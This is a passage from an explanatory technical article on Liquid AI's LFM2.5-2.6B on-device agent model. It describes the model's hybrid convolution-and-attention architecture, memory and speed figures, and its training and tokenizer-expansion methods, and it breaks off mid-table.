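# Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B: a small open-weight model for agents that run on phones and laptops

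## What Liquid AI released on 4 August 2026

LFM2.5-2.6B is a small language model that can run on a phone or laptop without a cloud service. Liquid AI, a US company that makes models for consumer devices, published it on 4 August 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A language model takes in text and continues it. Liquid AI trained this one to work as an agent, which means it can plan a task, call tools such as a file reader or a calendar, read the results and continue until the task is done. In its Hugging Face announcement, *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026), the company claimed that the model is competitive with models four times larger on tool use, instruction following and multi-step tasks.

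The release contains two models. LFM2.5-2.6B-Base comes from the first phases of training, in which the model learned to predict text using about 34 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Liquid AI recommends it only for heavy further training to specialize it in a single language such as Japanese or a field such as medicine, to adapt it to a company's private data, or to try out new training methods. LFM2.5-2.6B is the same network after post-training, the later rounds of training that turned it into an agent.

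Both models handle only text, so an agent that uses them needs another program to turn screenshots or voice messages into text first. Both have 2.69 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training; the 2.6B in the name is this figure rounded down. Their context window, the most text they can take into account at once, is 131,072 tokens, written as 128K because it is 128 times 1,024. They cover 16 languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Hindi and Arabic.

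The post-trained model always writes out its reasoning before it answers, even when replying to a greeting. Users don't have to switch this on, because the chat template (the fixed format in which software wraps a conversation before the model reads it) opens a reasoning passage at the start of every reply.

### The company

Liquid AI grew out of research on the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2017 Ramin Hasani, then a graduate student, was modelling in software how the worm learns. According to Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better*, the MIT computer scientist Daniela Rus heard about this from Hasani's adviser at a conference. Rus was training far larger networks to drive cars, and invited Hasani to MIT. Their work led to the "liquid neural network", a small network whose parameters can keep changing after training. In a 2023 test, one with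 34 artificial neurons and about 12,000 parameters steered a drone towards a familiar object in unfamiliar places, and did better than a standard network with about 250,000 parameters.

Hasani, Rus, Mathias Lechner and Alexander Amini started the company around then as a spin-out of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. Liquid AI lists Hasani as chief executive, Lechner as chief technology officer and Amini as chief science officer. LFM2.5-2.6B is a more conventional network than you might expect from the worm story. It consists mainly of short convolutions and attention layers, and its parameters stay fixed after training. The sample code on the model's Hugging Face page uses a question about the worm, "What is C. elegans?", as its test question.

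Liquid AI's business is putting models into other companies' devices. It raised $46.6 million in seed money in 2023 and $250 million in December 2024, in a round led by the chipmaker AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI raises $250M led by AMD* (2024). By then it already had a 1.3-billion-parameter model for phones. Mercedes-Benz (2026) announced a multi-year partnership in April to run Liquid AI's models inside its cars in North America, and Liquid AI's *News and Updates* listed them as in production there by 5 November. In September, Liquid AI brought Liquid Context, which supplies agents with personal context on the device, to Qualcomm's phone and laptop chips (Constantin, 2026, *Liquid AI puts a personal context layer for agents on Snapdragon*). By Liquid AI's count, nearly 2.2 billion phones, PCs, wearables and cars a year could each host a model. The company has a strong commercial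 interest in small local models being good enough, which matters because nearly every number about LFM2.5-2.6B comes from Liquid AI.

### How an agent on a phone works

LFM2.5-2.6B only reads and writes text, so it needs a program around it, called a harness, to open files or change a calendar. Suppose a phone's owner asks it to read the notes from Tuesday's meeting, put the next meeting in the calendar, and say when it is. The harness opens the notes and adds the calendar entry. LFM2.5-2.6B works with the harnesses OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Pi.

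The harness gives the model the request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model reasons in writing, then writes a short line of code that names the file-reading tool and the file. Special markers around that line identify it as a call, so the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation. The model reads the notes, finds the date and writes a second call, to the calendar. Once the calendar confirms the entry, the model writes an ordinary sentence to the owner with the date and time. Liquid AI's model card, the technical description on Hugging Face, shows the same sequence with an example in which the model looks up a job candidate's status by ID number.

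The tool list, the notes, the reasoning, both calls and both results all take up room in the context window. The window holds 131,072 tokens, or roughly half a million characters of English, because a token from Liquid AI's enlarged vocabulary averages about four characters. That is more than this exchange needs, but a research agent that opens dozens of web pages can still fill the window.

The phone first reads the prompt, a phase called prefill, in which it can process many tokens of the notes at once. It then writes the answer in a phase called decode, one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Liquid AI measured a decode speed of 30 tokens per second on a phone. At that rate, 300 tokens of reasoning take ten seconds, and the calendar errand has three replies, each with its own reasoning.

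LFM2.5-2.6B is a dense model, so the phone's processor uses all of its parameters to generate each token. Liquid AI's LFM2.5-8B-A1B is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 1.5 billion of its 8.3 billion parameters per token. All 8.3 billion still have to fit in memory, which is a problem on a phone. LFM2.5-2.6B has 2.69 billion parameters, which take up about 5.4 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, which can reduce accuracy. At 4 bits each, they need about 1.3 gigabytes, plus some overhead.

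The text passes through 30 layers inside the model. When the model writes the meeting date into the calendar call, it may need to retrieve that date from hundreds of tokens back in the notes. Attention layers make this possible by letting each token draw on all earlier ones. For every token in the context, they store a key, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, the information it passes on. This store is called the KV cache, and it grows with the context. Each attention layer runs several searches in parallel, called query heads. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several heads share the same keys and values, which makes the cache smaller. Only 8 of the 30 layers in LFM2.5-2.6B use attention. The other 22 are gated short convolutions, which take little compute. They mix each token with the few tokens just before it and scale the result by gates, which are numbers the layer computes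 from the input.

The model learned to act as an agent during training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model imitates example answers, which could include a record of a calendar task completed correctly. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts the task itself and receives a reward based on how the attempt went, such as whether the meeting ended up on the right day. On-policy distillation also starts from the model's own attempt, but a stronger teacher model scores every token, so the model learns where it went wrong as well as whether it did.

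A characteristic failure of small models that reason at length is repeating the same passage until the context window is full. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this a doom loop. The phone agent, for example, might reach an unclear date in the notes, write "Wait, let me reconsider…", and then keep repeating that passage. This wastes time and battery, and the agent never adds the meeting to the calendar.

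### The case for local agents

In its launch post, *LFM2.5-2.6B*, Liquid AI offers developers "free inference, low latency, and real privacy". Inference means running a trained model, and latency means delay.

Most of Liquid AI's argument is about cost. Cloud providers generally charge by the token, and agents use a lot of tokens because they reason before each step and read back everything their tools return. There is no such charge on the owner's hardware, and the settings that Liquid AI supplies for OpenClaw list the price of both input and output as 0. The company expects developers to start building systems in which many agents run in parallel around the clock, on background jobs that "burn through millions of tokens at no marginal cost". That quantity is realistic, since a phone writing 30 tokens per second would produce about 2.6 million in a day, though it would have to stay plugged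 in. Electricity and wear add small marginal costs, and free tokens are worth less if a weaker model needs several attempts at a job that a stronger one gets right the first time.

The argument about delay is sound for short steps, because a local model doesn't wait for a network or a busy server. It also works where there is no signal. But its speed depends on the phone's own chip, and a model that reasons before every reply can spend at least as much time generating that reasoning as it saved by avoiding the network.

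Liquid AI's phrase "real privacy" is accurate for the model but too strong for most useful agents, because an agent's privacy also depends on its tools. The notes from Tuesday's meeting stay on the phone while the model reads them, but the calendar entry leaves the phone if the calendar is on a company's server, and any search query the agent sends goes out to the web. In *Liquid AI 發表 LFM2.5 開源模型 助企業建構在地 AI 工作流程*, an article about a larger Liquid AI model, 何 (2026) told business users that running the model locally does not make the whole workflow private. 何 advised them to restrict which tools an agent can reach, protect its passwords and keys, and require approval before important actions.

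To set one up, the user starts the model on their own machine behind an OpenAI-compatible interface, then gives the harness the interface's local address. Liquid AI also published a research agent that runs in a web browser and a demonstration of the model working through a task on a phone without cloud calls. Anyone can download the weights, but according to Liquid AI's *Text Models*, free use is limited to companies with up to $10 million in annual revenue.

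### Recommended and discouraged uses

In the model card, Liquid AI recommends LFM2.5-2.6B for agentic workloads, tool use, data extraction, long-context work and retrieval-augmented generation (in which a program looks up relevant documents and the model answers from them). The calendar errand fits this list well because the notes contain everything the model needs.

Liquid AI does not recommend the model for agentic coding, where an agent edits a project's files, runs the program and fixes what breaks. The Hugging Face announcement gives the same advice for coding: "reach for something bigger". In the launch post, the company adds that larger models may also be better for "more complex agentic tasks". This is a notable concession for a model marketed for agents, and it leaves unclear which tasks are too complex for it.

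The card also warns against knowledge-heavy tasks. If the phone's owner asks who founded the client's company and the notes don't mention it, the model has to rely on the knowledge stored in its parameters. *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, Liquid AI's launch post for the larger sibling, explains that models with few parameters can store only limited knowledge and so hallucinate, or make up answers, more often.

Despite this warning, Liquid AI wrote in its Hugging Face announcement that the model "leads on knowledge" among the five it compared. The two statements can both be true because the test, AA-Omniscience, penalizes wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. In Liquid AI's run, LFM2.5-2.6B answered only about 8% of the questions correctly. Of the rest, it declined to answer 59%, the highest share among the five models, which the test calls the non-hallucination rate. Out of 100 questions, it got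 about 8 right, declined about 54 and got about 38 wrong. When it can't answer correctly, it declines more often than its rivals do, which is useful in an agent, but it still needs a search tool for facts such as the founder's name.

### The model's place in the series

LFM stands for Liquid Foundation Model. In names such as 8B-A1B, the first number is the total number of parameters, and the number after the A is roughly how many are active for each token.

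- **10 July 2025: LFM2.** This generation introduced the mix of short convolutions and attention that LFM2.5-2.6B inherits. The date comes from a company press release, ITWeb Africa's *Liquid AI Releases World’s Fastest and Best-Performing Open-Source Small Foundation Models* (2025).
- **5 January 2026: LFM2.5-1.2B.** Liquid AI opened the LFM2.5 series with a base model, a general assistant, a Japanese version, and models for images and audio.
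- **28 May 2026: LFM2.5-8B-A1B.** AI Beat (2026) gives the day. Liquid AI described this mixture of experts as "a first step" towards fully private agents on the device.
- **4 August 2026: LFM2.5-2.6B.**
- **13 October 2026: LFM2.5-24B-A2B.** In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), the company called this mixture of experts the largest and final model of the LFM2.5 family.
- **27 October 2026: LFM3.** Twelve weeks after the release of LFM2.5-2.6B, Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) presented a new generation, including a text model with 1.7 billion parameters that the company says outperforms it.

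## The 2025 design: mostly short convolutions, with a few attention layers

LFM2.5-2.6B has the same kinds of layers, in the same numbers and widths, as LFM2-2.6B, which Liquid AI released in 2025. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (Liquid AI, 2025) explains how the company chose them.

A standard language model uses attention in every layer, which is demanding for a phone. Each layer compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Each layer also adds its own keys and values to the KV cache, which takes up memory. Researchers had already built hybrids, which keep attention in some layers and use a less demanding operation in the others. Liquid AI wanted to know which of these operations works best on a phone's CPU, its general-purpose processor, and how few attention layers would be enough.

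### Searching on real devices

The company ran an automated search over complete designs, which differed in their mix of layers, order, width and depth. In place of attention, a design could use short convolutions of various lengths, sliding-window attention (which draws only on a fixed number of recent tokens), state-space layers or linear attention. A state-space layer keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed amount of memory and updates it at every token. Linear attention does something similar with a fixed-size table of keys and values. The options also included liquid time-constant networks, the invention that gave the company its name.

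Liquid AI judged quality by training each candidate on a reference dataset and scoring it on more than 50 internal tests. These included tests of knowledge recall, multi-step reasoning, instruction following, tool use, mathematics and long contexts.

To measure delay and memory use, Liquid AI ran the candidates on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone and an AMD Ryzen HX 370 laptop chip. It used the same inference software it planned to ship, stored the parameters in about 4 bits each, and handled one request at a time. It recorded the wait for the first token, the time for each later token, prompt-reading speed, and peak memory with 4K and 32K tokens in the context.

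Liquid AI rejected any candidate that exceeded the limits on delay or memory. Among the rest, it looked for designs on the Pareto frontier. A design is on this frontier if no other design is at least as good on quality, delay and memory and better on at least one of them. Liquid AI ranked the candidates by hypervolume improvement. If you plot the three measures as axes, the designs on the frontier enclose a volume, and a new design's score is the volume it adds. A design that offers good quality at a memory size where every earlier design was poor adds much more volume than one that is slightly better than an existing design.

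### Why Liquid AI dropped STAR's measures

Liquid AI had already published a search method that used measurements that took less compute. *STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues, 2024) represented each design as a string of digits, called a genome. Five digits described each layer's type and whether and how it shared weights or intermediate results with other layers. The program scored a population of genomes, picked good ones as parents, swapped segments between them, changed some digits at random and scored the offspring.

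Thomas and colleagues scored the designs with proxies. They measured quality by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and efficiency by parameter count or cache size. When they optimized for quality and cache size, seven of the eight designs they tested performed at least as well as the standard ones, with caches up to 37% smaller than those of ordinary hybrids and 90% smaller than those of all-attention models. They did most of this work on small models, and scaled designs from 125 million parameters up to 1 billion.

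Liquid AI wrote in the technical report that these proxies "do not transfer reliably" to task scores or to delay and memory use on a device. A calculation of cache size leaves out how long a phone takes to run each layer, which depends on whether the phone's software has a fast routine for that operation. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so a model can score well while failing on the few that matter most to an agent, such as the date in the meeting notes. Liquid AI cites several studies in which models without attention matched attention models on perplexity but did worse at retrieving or copying earlier text.

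The company found that measuring the right things mattered much more than which layers it included or which search algorithm it used. Its two accounts describe the same new measurements but differ slightly on the algorithm. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2*, the July 2025 launch post, credits STAR with finding the design after the company replaced both proxies. The December report calls STAR an "earlier academic prototype" and doesn't name the algorithm that replaced it.

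### What the search found

At every model size, the search led to what Liquid AI calls a "minimal hybrid" of mostly gated short convolutions and a few grouped-query attention layers. Adding state-space layers, linear attention or extra convolutions did not improve the overall quality score within the same device limits, and usually increased delay or memory use.

This is surprising because many recent hybrids rely on state-space or linear-attention layers. Those layers usually contain a short convolution, though, and Liquid AI's search could keep either the whole layer or only the convolution, which allowed the company to compare the two. Liquid AI concluded that the short convolution provides most of the benefit, as long as a few attention layers handle distant text. The final design also omits the company's own liquid time-constant networks.

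Liquid AI describes this finding in words, without scores for the rejected designs, so outsiders can't tell how close they came. The comparison was also made within the same device limits, so a layer that improves quality can still be rejected if it runs slowly on a phone. Liquid AI says it used so many short convolutions because it was targeting phone CPUs and existing software libraries already run convolutions efficiently on them. In the technical report, it doesn't claim that the design is the best one for servers or other kinds of chip. When Liquid AI repeated the search for LFM3 in 2026 on 14 combinations of device and software, short convolutions still filled over half the layers, but sliding-window attention replaced some of them.

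The basic design has some outside support. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) describes a much smaller model for CPUs that uses the same convolution block and keeps attention in only six layers.

### One token through a gated short convolution

Inside the model, each token is a list of 2,048 numbers, one for each of 2,048 channels. A gated short convolution takes these lists, written $h$, and performs four steps:

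$$(B, C, \tilde{h}) = \mathrm{Linear}(h)$$
$$y = B \odot \tilde{h}$$
$$z = \mathrm{Conv}_k(y)$$
$$o = \mathrm{Linear_{out}}(C \odot z)$$

The first step multiplies each token's list by a matrix of learned parameters to produce three new lists of the same length. $\tilde{h}$ holds the content, and $B$ and $C$ are the gates. $\odot$ means multiplying two lists number by number. $\mathrm{Conv}_k$ is the convolution, a weighted sum over the current token and the $k-1$ tokens before it. The kernel size $k$ is 3 in LFM2, so each token mixes with the two before it. The last step multiplies the result by another learned matrix, which combines the channels.

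Suppose the meeting notes contain the words "moved to Tuesday", that each word is one token, and that the layer is now processing "Tuesday". In a single channel, with made-up numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | moved | to | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content $\tilde{h}$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| First gate $B$ | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Gated content $y$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Convolution weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

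The gate has removed "to", which carries little information here, and amplified "moved". The convolution then gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 4.5. If the second gate $C$ for "Tuesday" is 2, the result in this channel is 9. The same calculation happens in the other 2,047 channels, each with its own three convolution weights, and the final matrix combines the results into an output for "Tuesday" that includes some information that something moved.

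When the next token, "at", arrives, the convolution covers "to", "Tuesday" and "at", but no longer "moved". The phone therefore needs to store only the last two values of $y$ in each channel. As *Daedalus-150M* points out for its own version of the block, this means the layer does the same amount of work to generate token 2,000 as token 2.

The three convolution weights are fixed after training, but the gates depend on the text. The total weight with which an earlier token $j$ contributes to the current token $i$ is

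$$T_{ij} = C_i \, K_{i-j} \, B_j$$

where $K_{i-j}$ is the convolution weight for that distance. For "moved" and "Tuesday", it is 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5, and in another sentence the same layer would compute a different number. Thomas and colleagues call operations of this kind linear input-varying systems, a family that also includes attention. This is what remains of the "liquid" idea in LFM2: the way the layer mixes tokens changes with its input.

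A stack of these layers reaches further than a single one, because the two previous tokens already carry information from the tokens before them. Each layer adds two tokens of reach, so the 22 convolution layers in the 2.6B model reach back 44 tokens. That is enough for a phrase or a short sentence, and information from further back has to come through attention.

### The 30 layers and their parameters

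In the 2.6B layout, layers 3, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 25 and 28 of the 30 are attention layers, and the other 22 are convolution layers. Each attention layer has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. Each key or value is a list of 64 numbers.

After its convolution or attention step, every layer has a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The block expands the token's 2,048 numbers to 10,752, does this a second time with a different matrix, uses one result to gate the other, and compresses the product back to 2,048. That takes three large matrices per layer, and they make up most of the model:

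| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward blocks | 30 × 3 × 2,048 × 10,752 | 1.98 billion |
| Convolution layers | 22 × (4 × 2,048 × 2,048 + 3 × 2,048) | 0.37 billion |
| Attention layers | 8 × (2 × 2,048 × 2,048 + 2 × 2,048 × 512) | 0.08 billion |
| Embeddings | 128,000 × 2,048 | 0.26 billion |

The embeddings are a table with one row of 2,048 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model uses the same table to read tokens and to choose the next one, so its parameters are counted only once. The table has 128,000 rows in the 2026 model, up from 65,536 in LFM2-2.6B. Including a small number of normalization weights, the 2026 model has 2,697,198,592 parameters, which Liquid AI gives as 2.69 billion.

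Feed-forward blocks hold nearly three quarters of the parameters, and attention layers hold about 3%. A convolution layer has more parameters than an attention layer, about 16.8 million against 10.5 million. Nearly all of them are in the matrices before and after the convolution, which itself has just 6,144. Replacing attention with convolutions therefore reduces the comparisons between tokens and the memory needed to store data about earlier tokens, but it doesn't make the model smaller.

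The calculation above also resolves a contradiction in Liquid AI's model card for LFM2-2.6B. In August 2026, the card's table still listed 22 convolution and 8 attention layers, while the text below it gave 10 and 6. The table is right, because with the older vocabulary the calculation gives exactly the 2,569,272,320 parameters that the table lists. A model of the same width with 10 and 6 layers would have about 1.4 billion. The text is probably left over from the smaller LFM2 models, which do have 10 and 6.

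An outside developer who converted Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B to run on Apple's software lists the same layout for the 2026 model.

### What the KV cache costs

In each attention layer, a token adds 8 keys and 8 values of 64 numbers each to the cache, or 1,024 numbers in total. At 16 bits per number, that takes 2 KiB (2,048 bytes). The eight attention layers together use 16 KiB per token, so the cache for a full context window of 131,072 tokens takes up 2 GiB, or about 2.1 billion bytes.

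If all 30 layers used the same attention, each token would need 60 KiB and a full window would need 7.5 GiB. That would fill most of the memory in many phones before counting the model. Sharing keys and values between query heads saves about as much memory. If each of the 32 query heads had its own keys and values, the eight attention layers would need 8 GiB for a full window.

The convolution layers add almost no memory. Each stores two past values for each of 2,048 channels, which takes 8 KiB, so all 22 layers need 176 KiB regardless of the text's length. The attention layers use the same amount to store 11 tokens.

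Even so, a 2 GiB cache is large for a small model, and takes up more memory than the model's weights do at 4 bits each. A full cache also slows the model down, because the processor has to read all the weights and the whole cache from memory to generate each token. With a full context window, it reads about two and a half times as much data as with an empty one. This would slow down an agent that opens dozens of web pages, but would barely affect one that reads a page of meeting notes.

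### The speed tests of 2025

Liquid AI tested the finished models on a Samsung Galaxy S25, a newer phone than the one used in the search, with each parameter stored in about 4 bits. In the table, 1K and 4K are prompt lengths in tokens, and all figures are in tokens per second.

| Model | Prefill, 1K | Decode, 1K | Decode, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 143 | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98 | 26.1 | 19.2 |
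| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 83 | 24.9 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79 | 24.2 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

LFM2-2.6B was the fastest of these on every measure. After a 1K-token prompt, it generated 33.8 tokens per second, about twice the 17.2 of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Much of that gap comes from Qwen3-4B's larger size. It has roughly 1.6 times as many parameters, and a phone has to read all of them for every token, so you would expect it to be slower with any architecture.

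The effect of the architecture is easier to see in how much the models slow down as the prompt grows. Between the 1K and the 4K prompt, LFM2-2.6B lost 11% of its decode speed and Qwen3-4B lost 34%, as the cache calculation predicts. But Granite-4.0-H-Micro, from an IBM family that combines attention with state-space layers, lost only 6%, and Google's Gemma-3-4B lost 2%. Both were still slower than LFM2-2.6B at 4K, but the gap had narrowed. Liquid AI did not test longer prompts, though an agent's context can easily grow to many times 4K.

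Results on the AMD laptop chip were similar, with 50.3 tokens per second for LFM2-2.6B and 31.0 for Qwen3-4B after a 1K prompt. That test is a weaker check on the design because Liquid AI had used the same chip in the search.

LFM2-2.6B is fast, but in Liquid AI's own tests it scored lower than Qwen3-4B on 10 of 12 benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it got 64.4% against 72.3%. Llama-3.2-3B is a fairer comparison because it is closer in size. LFM2-2.6B beat it on 11 of the 12 benchmarks and generated about 1.4 times as many tokens per second. Architecture alone doesn't explain the scores, since the models also differ in their training, but Liquid AI evidently didn't have to give up general quality to get the speed.

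### How much depends on eight attention layers

None of these tests measured whether the model can find one fact in a very long text. A meeting date 3,000 tokens back in the notes is far outside the convolutions' range, so the model can use it in the calendar call only through the eight attention layers.

Experiments on other hybrids suggest that this dependence is strict. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention in three hybrids from the RecurrentGemma and Jamba families. Retrieval accuracy fell to 0%, and better prompts did not help. The remaining layers in those models carry a running summary of the whole text, which could in principle have made up for some of the loss. LFM2's convolutions carry no such summary, so they would be even less able to compensate.

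In the same study, retrieval remained nearly perfect when Michalak and Abreu kept only 15% of the attention heads, so a small amount of attention can be enough if the right heads are kept.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) shows how concentrated the ability to retrieve information from the prompt can be. The study cut off Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with 32 layers, after different layers and asked it to look up values in its prompt. Retrieval appeared abruptly once the shortened model included one particular attention layer, while general knowledge improved gradually with depth. The paper's title says that linear attention "builds the query", meaning it helps work out what to look for. LFM2's convolutions could plausibly do similar work, since what to look for often depends on the last few words, but they couldn't fetch the answer.

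*The Key Handoff* (2026) found that in four of the seven hybrids it examined, retrieval could continue after the last attention layer, because later layers read from their running summaries. Retrieval therefore doesn't depend only on attention in every hybrid, but that is still a good description of the 2.6B layout, in which two convolution layers follow the last attention layer. Those two layers reach back four tokens, so they can use a more distant fact only if attention has already moved it within that range.

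It is harder to judge how well this works at 131,072 tokens. The nearest comparison comes from *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025), which converted a 3-billion-parameter all-attention model into a hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers, close to LFM2's 8 in 30. When asked to find a short passage hidden in a long filler text, the hybrid was nearly perfect up to 65,536 tokens. At 131,072, both models got worse, and the hybrid lost more than the original. The test was easy because there was only one passage to find, and the hybrid's other layers could retain information over longer spans than LFM2's convolutions. However, a model trained as a hybrid from the start might do better than a converted one.

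Later training can also damage retrieval. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes hybrids that lose long-range recall after fine-tuning on written reasoning. LFM2.5-2.6B went through a great deal of such training and has few attention layers, so it is reasonable to test it for the same loss, though neither fact is evidence that the model has the problem.

In 2025, Liquid AI wrote that LFM2, which had a context window of 32,768 tokens, works best on "short to medium context interactions". LFM2.5-2.6B has a window four times as long and the same eight attention layers. The benchmarks Liquid AI published at the model's launch did not include a dedicated long-context test.

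## January to July 2026: more training text, a larger vocabulary, a longer context

LFM2.5-2.6B has the same layers as its 2025 predecessor, so any improvement has to come from its training or its vocabulary. Liquid AI first introduced the additional training text, larger vocabulary and longer context in two other models. It trained LFM2.5-1.2B, released in January 2026, on far more text, but *LFM2.5 1.2B Base* still lists the old vocabulary and a context window of 32,768 tokens. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, released in May, was trained on even more text and has about twice the vocabulary and four times the context window. LFM2.5-2.6B has all three changes, but Liquid AI published detailed measurements of them only for the 8B model.

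### From 10 trillion tokens to 34 trillion

In pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely. For the dense LFM2 models of 2025, Liquid AI used about 75% English text, 20% text in other languages and 5% code. It trained the models on 10 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens, then on another 1 trillion tokens of higher-quality text in sequences of up to 32,768.

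The 2026 models read roughly three times as much:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B (2025) | 2.57 billion | 10 trillion | 3,900 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B (January 2026) | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 23,900 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B (May 2026) | 8.3 billion | 38 trillion | 4,600 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B (August 2026) | 2.70 billion | 34 trillion | 12,600 |

These totals are not quite comparable because the 10 trillion for LFM2-2.6B leaves out the final 1 trillion, while the 38 trillion for the 8B model includes the equivalent phase. Liquid AI doesn't say whether the 34 trillion includes that phase.

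A ratio of 12,600 is extreme by the usual yardstick. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best use of a fixed amount of training compute, and arrived at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so for LFM2.5-2.6B the total is about

$$6 \times 2.7\ \text{billion} \times 34\ \text{trillion} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{23}$$

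Under the DeepMind rule, Liquid AI would have used that compute to train a model with about 68 billion parameters on only 1.4 trillion tokens. That model would probably predict text better, but it could not run on a phone, because it would take up 34 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and need about 25 times as much computation per generated token as LFM2.5-2.6B.

The DeepMind ratio accounts only for the compute used in training. Liquid AI trains a model once, and its users run it for as long as they like on their own hardware. More training text makes the model better without making it slower or larger, so it can be worth adding even when each extra trillion tokens helps less than the one before.

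More text doesn't remove the limit on how many facts a small model can store. Liquid AI roughly tripled the training text of its 8B model, from 12 trillion tokens to 38 trillion, but accuracy on the factual test AA-Omniscience rose only from 7.33% to 8.67%. Later training to decline questions the model was unsure about may have lowered the second figure, since some of its guesses would have been correct. Its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose from 26.00 to 56.47, but much of that gain probably came from post-training.

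Liquid AI also used a teacher in the 2025 pre-training, an internal version of its older LFM1-7B. The text itself supplies one correct answer at each position. If the notes read "the meeting moved to Tuesday", the correct answer after "to" is "Tuesday", but a good teacher would also give some probability to "Wednesday" and "noon", which is extra information for the student. To save storage, Liquid AI kept only the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens at each position and trained the student to reduce this sum:

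$$D(P_T, P_S) + P_T \, D_\tau(p_T, p_S)$$

$D$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the total probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the 32 tokens as a group, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are each token's share of those totals. $\tau$ is a temperature, a setting that evens out the shares so that less likely tokens count for more. Liquid AI applies the temperature only within the group, because otherwise it would be comparing 32 tokens with a full vocabulary, which can make training unstable. The company hasn't said whether it kept this method for the extra training tokens in 2026.

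### Extending the vocabulary of a trained model

A tokenizer divides text into tokens before the model processes it. Liquid AI's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds its vocabulary from a sample of text. BPE starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token and repeats this until the vocabulary is full, producing an ordered list of merge rules. Common words in the sample's main languages become single tokens, while words in rarer languages stay split into several tokens.

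Liquid AI had built its 2025 vocabulary of 65,536 entries for English, code and seven other languages, which did not include Thai, Hindi or Vietnamese. A Thai character takes three bytes, and the old tokenizer often split one across tokens, using about 1.5 tokens per character. Makers of large cloud models can avoid this with a bigger vocabulary, but on a phone that noticeably slows the model, because the processor has to read the whole embedding table each time the model chooses a token.

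*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Liquid AI extended the vocabulary of the 8B model after it had been trained on 35 trillion tokens. Training a new model with a new tokenizer would have meant discarding that training. The team kept the old merge rules and continued BPE from there on a more multilingual sample. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) independently developed this way of building a tokenizer in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*.

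Because the new rules come after the old ones, every new token consists of old tokens. For example, if the old tokenizer split *pertemuan*, the Indonesian word for "meeting", into *per*, *tem* and *uan*, the new rules could merge *per* with *tem*, and then the result with *uan*, making the whole word one token. An older approach trains a separate tokenizer for the new language and adds its entries to the existing vocabulary, but those entries don't necessarily divide into old tokens.

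Of the 64,400 entries in use in the old vocabulary, 63,151 carried over unchanged. The new vocabulary adds 61,866 entries, and the rest of its 128,000 places are unused.

Each new token also needs a row in the embedding table. Smith and colleagues started each row at the mean of the rows for its parts:

$$E_{\text{new}}[t] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_{\text{old}}[t_i]$$

Here $t$ is the new token and $t_1$ to $t_N$ are the old tokens that make it up. If the first numbers in the rows for *per*, *tem* and *uan* are 0.6, 0.0 and 0.3, the first number in the row for *pertemuan* is their average, 0.3. Adding the rows without averaging would have produced unusually large values for tokens with many parts.

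This starting point is rough. The model chooses its next token by scoring each row of the table, and a new token's score starts as the average of its parts' scores. Just before the word *pertemuan*, the piece *per* should score highly, but *tem* and *uan* should not, because they come later. The whole word therefore starts with a middling score, and the model has to learn when to use it.

### Recovering the lost quality

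Smith and colleagues trained the 8B model in two stages after the swap. In the first, they trained only the new rows, on 600 billion tokens of text weighted towards the poorly covered languages, and froze everything else. In the second, they trained the whole model on 400 billion tokens of more balanced multilingual text. They tested it on eight benchmarks along the way:

| Score | Before the swap | After the swap | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
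|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 30.7 | 28.1 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| Mathematics | 54.4 | 49.6 | 54.3 | 57.2 |
| Code | 30.9 | 20.8 | 27.9 | 37.2 |
| Multilingual | 50.9 | 46.3 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| Average of all eight | 44.7 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 48.3 |

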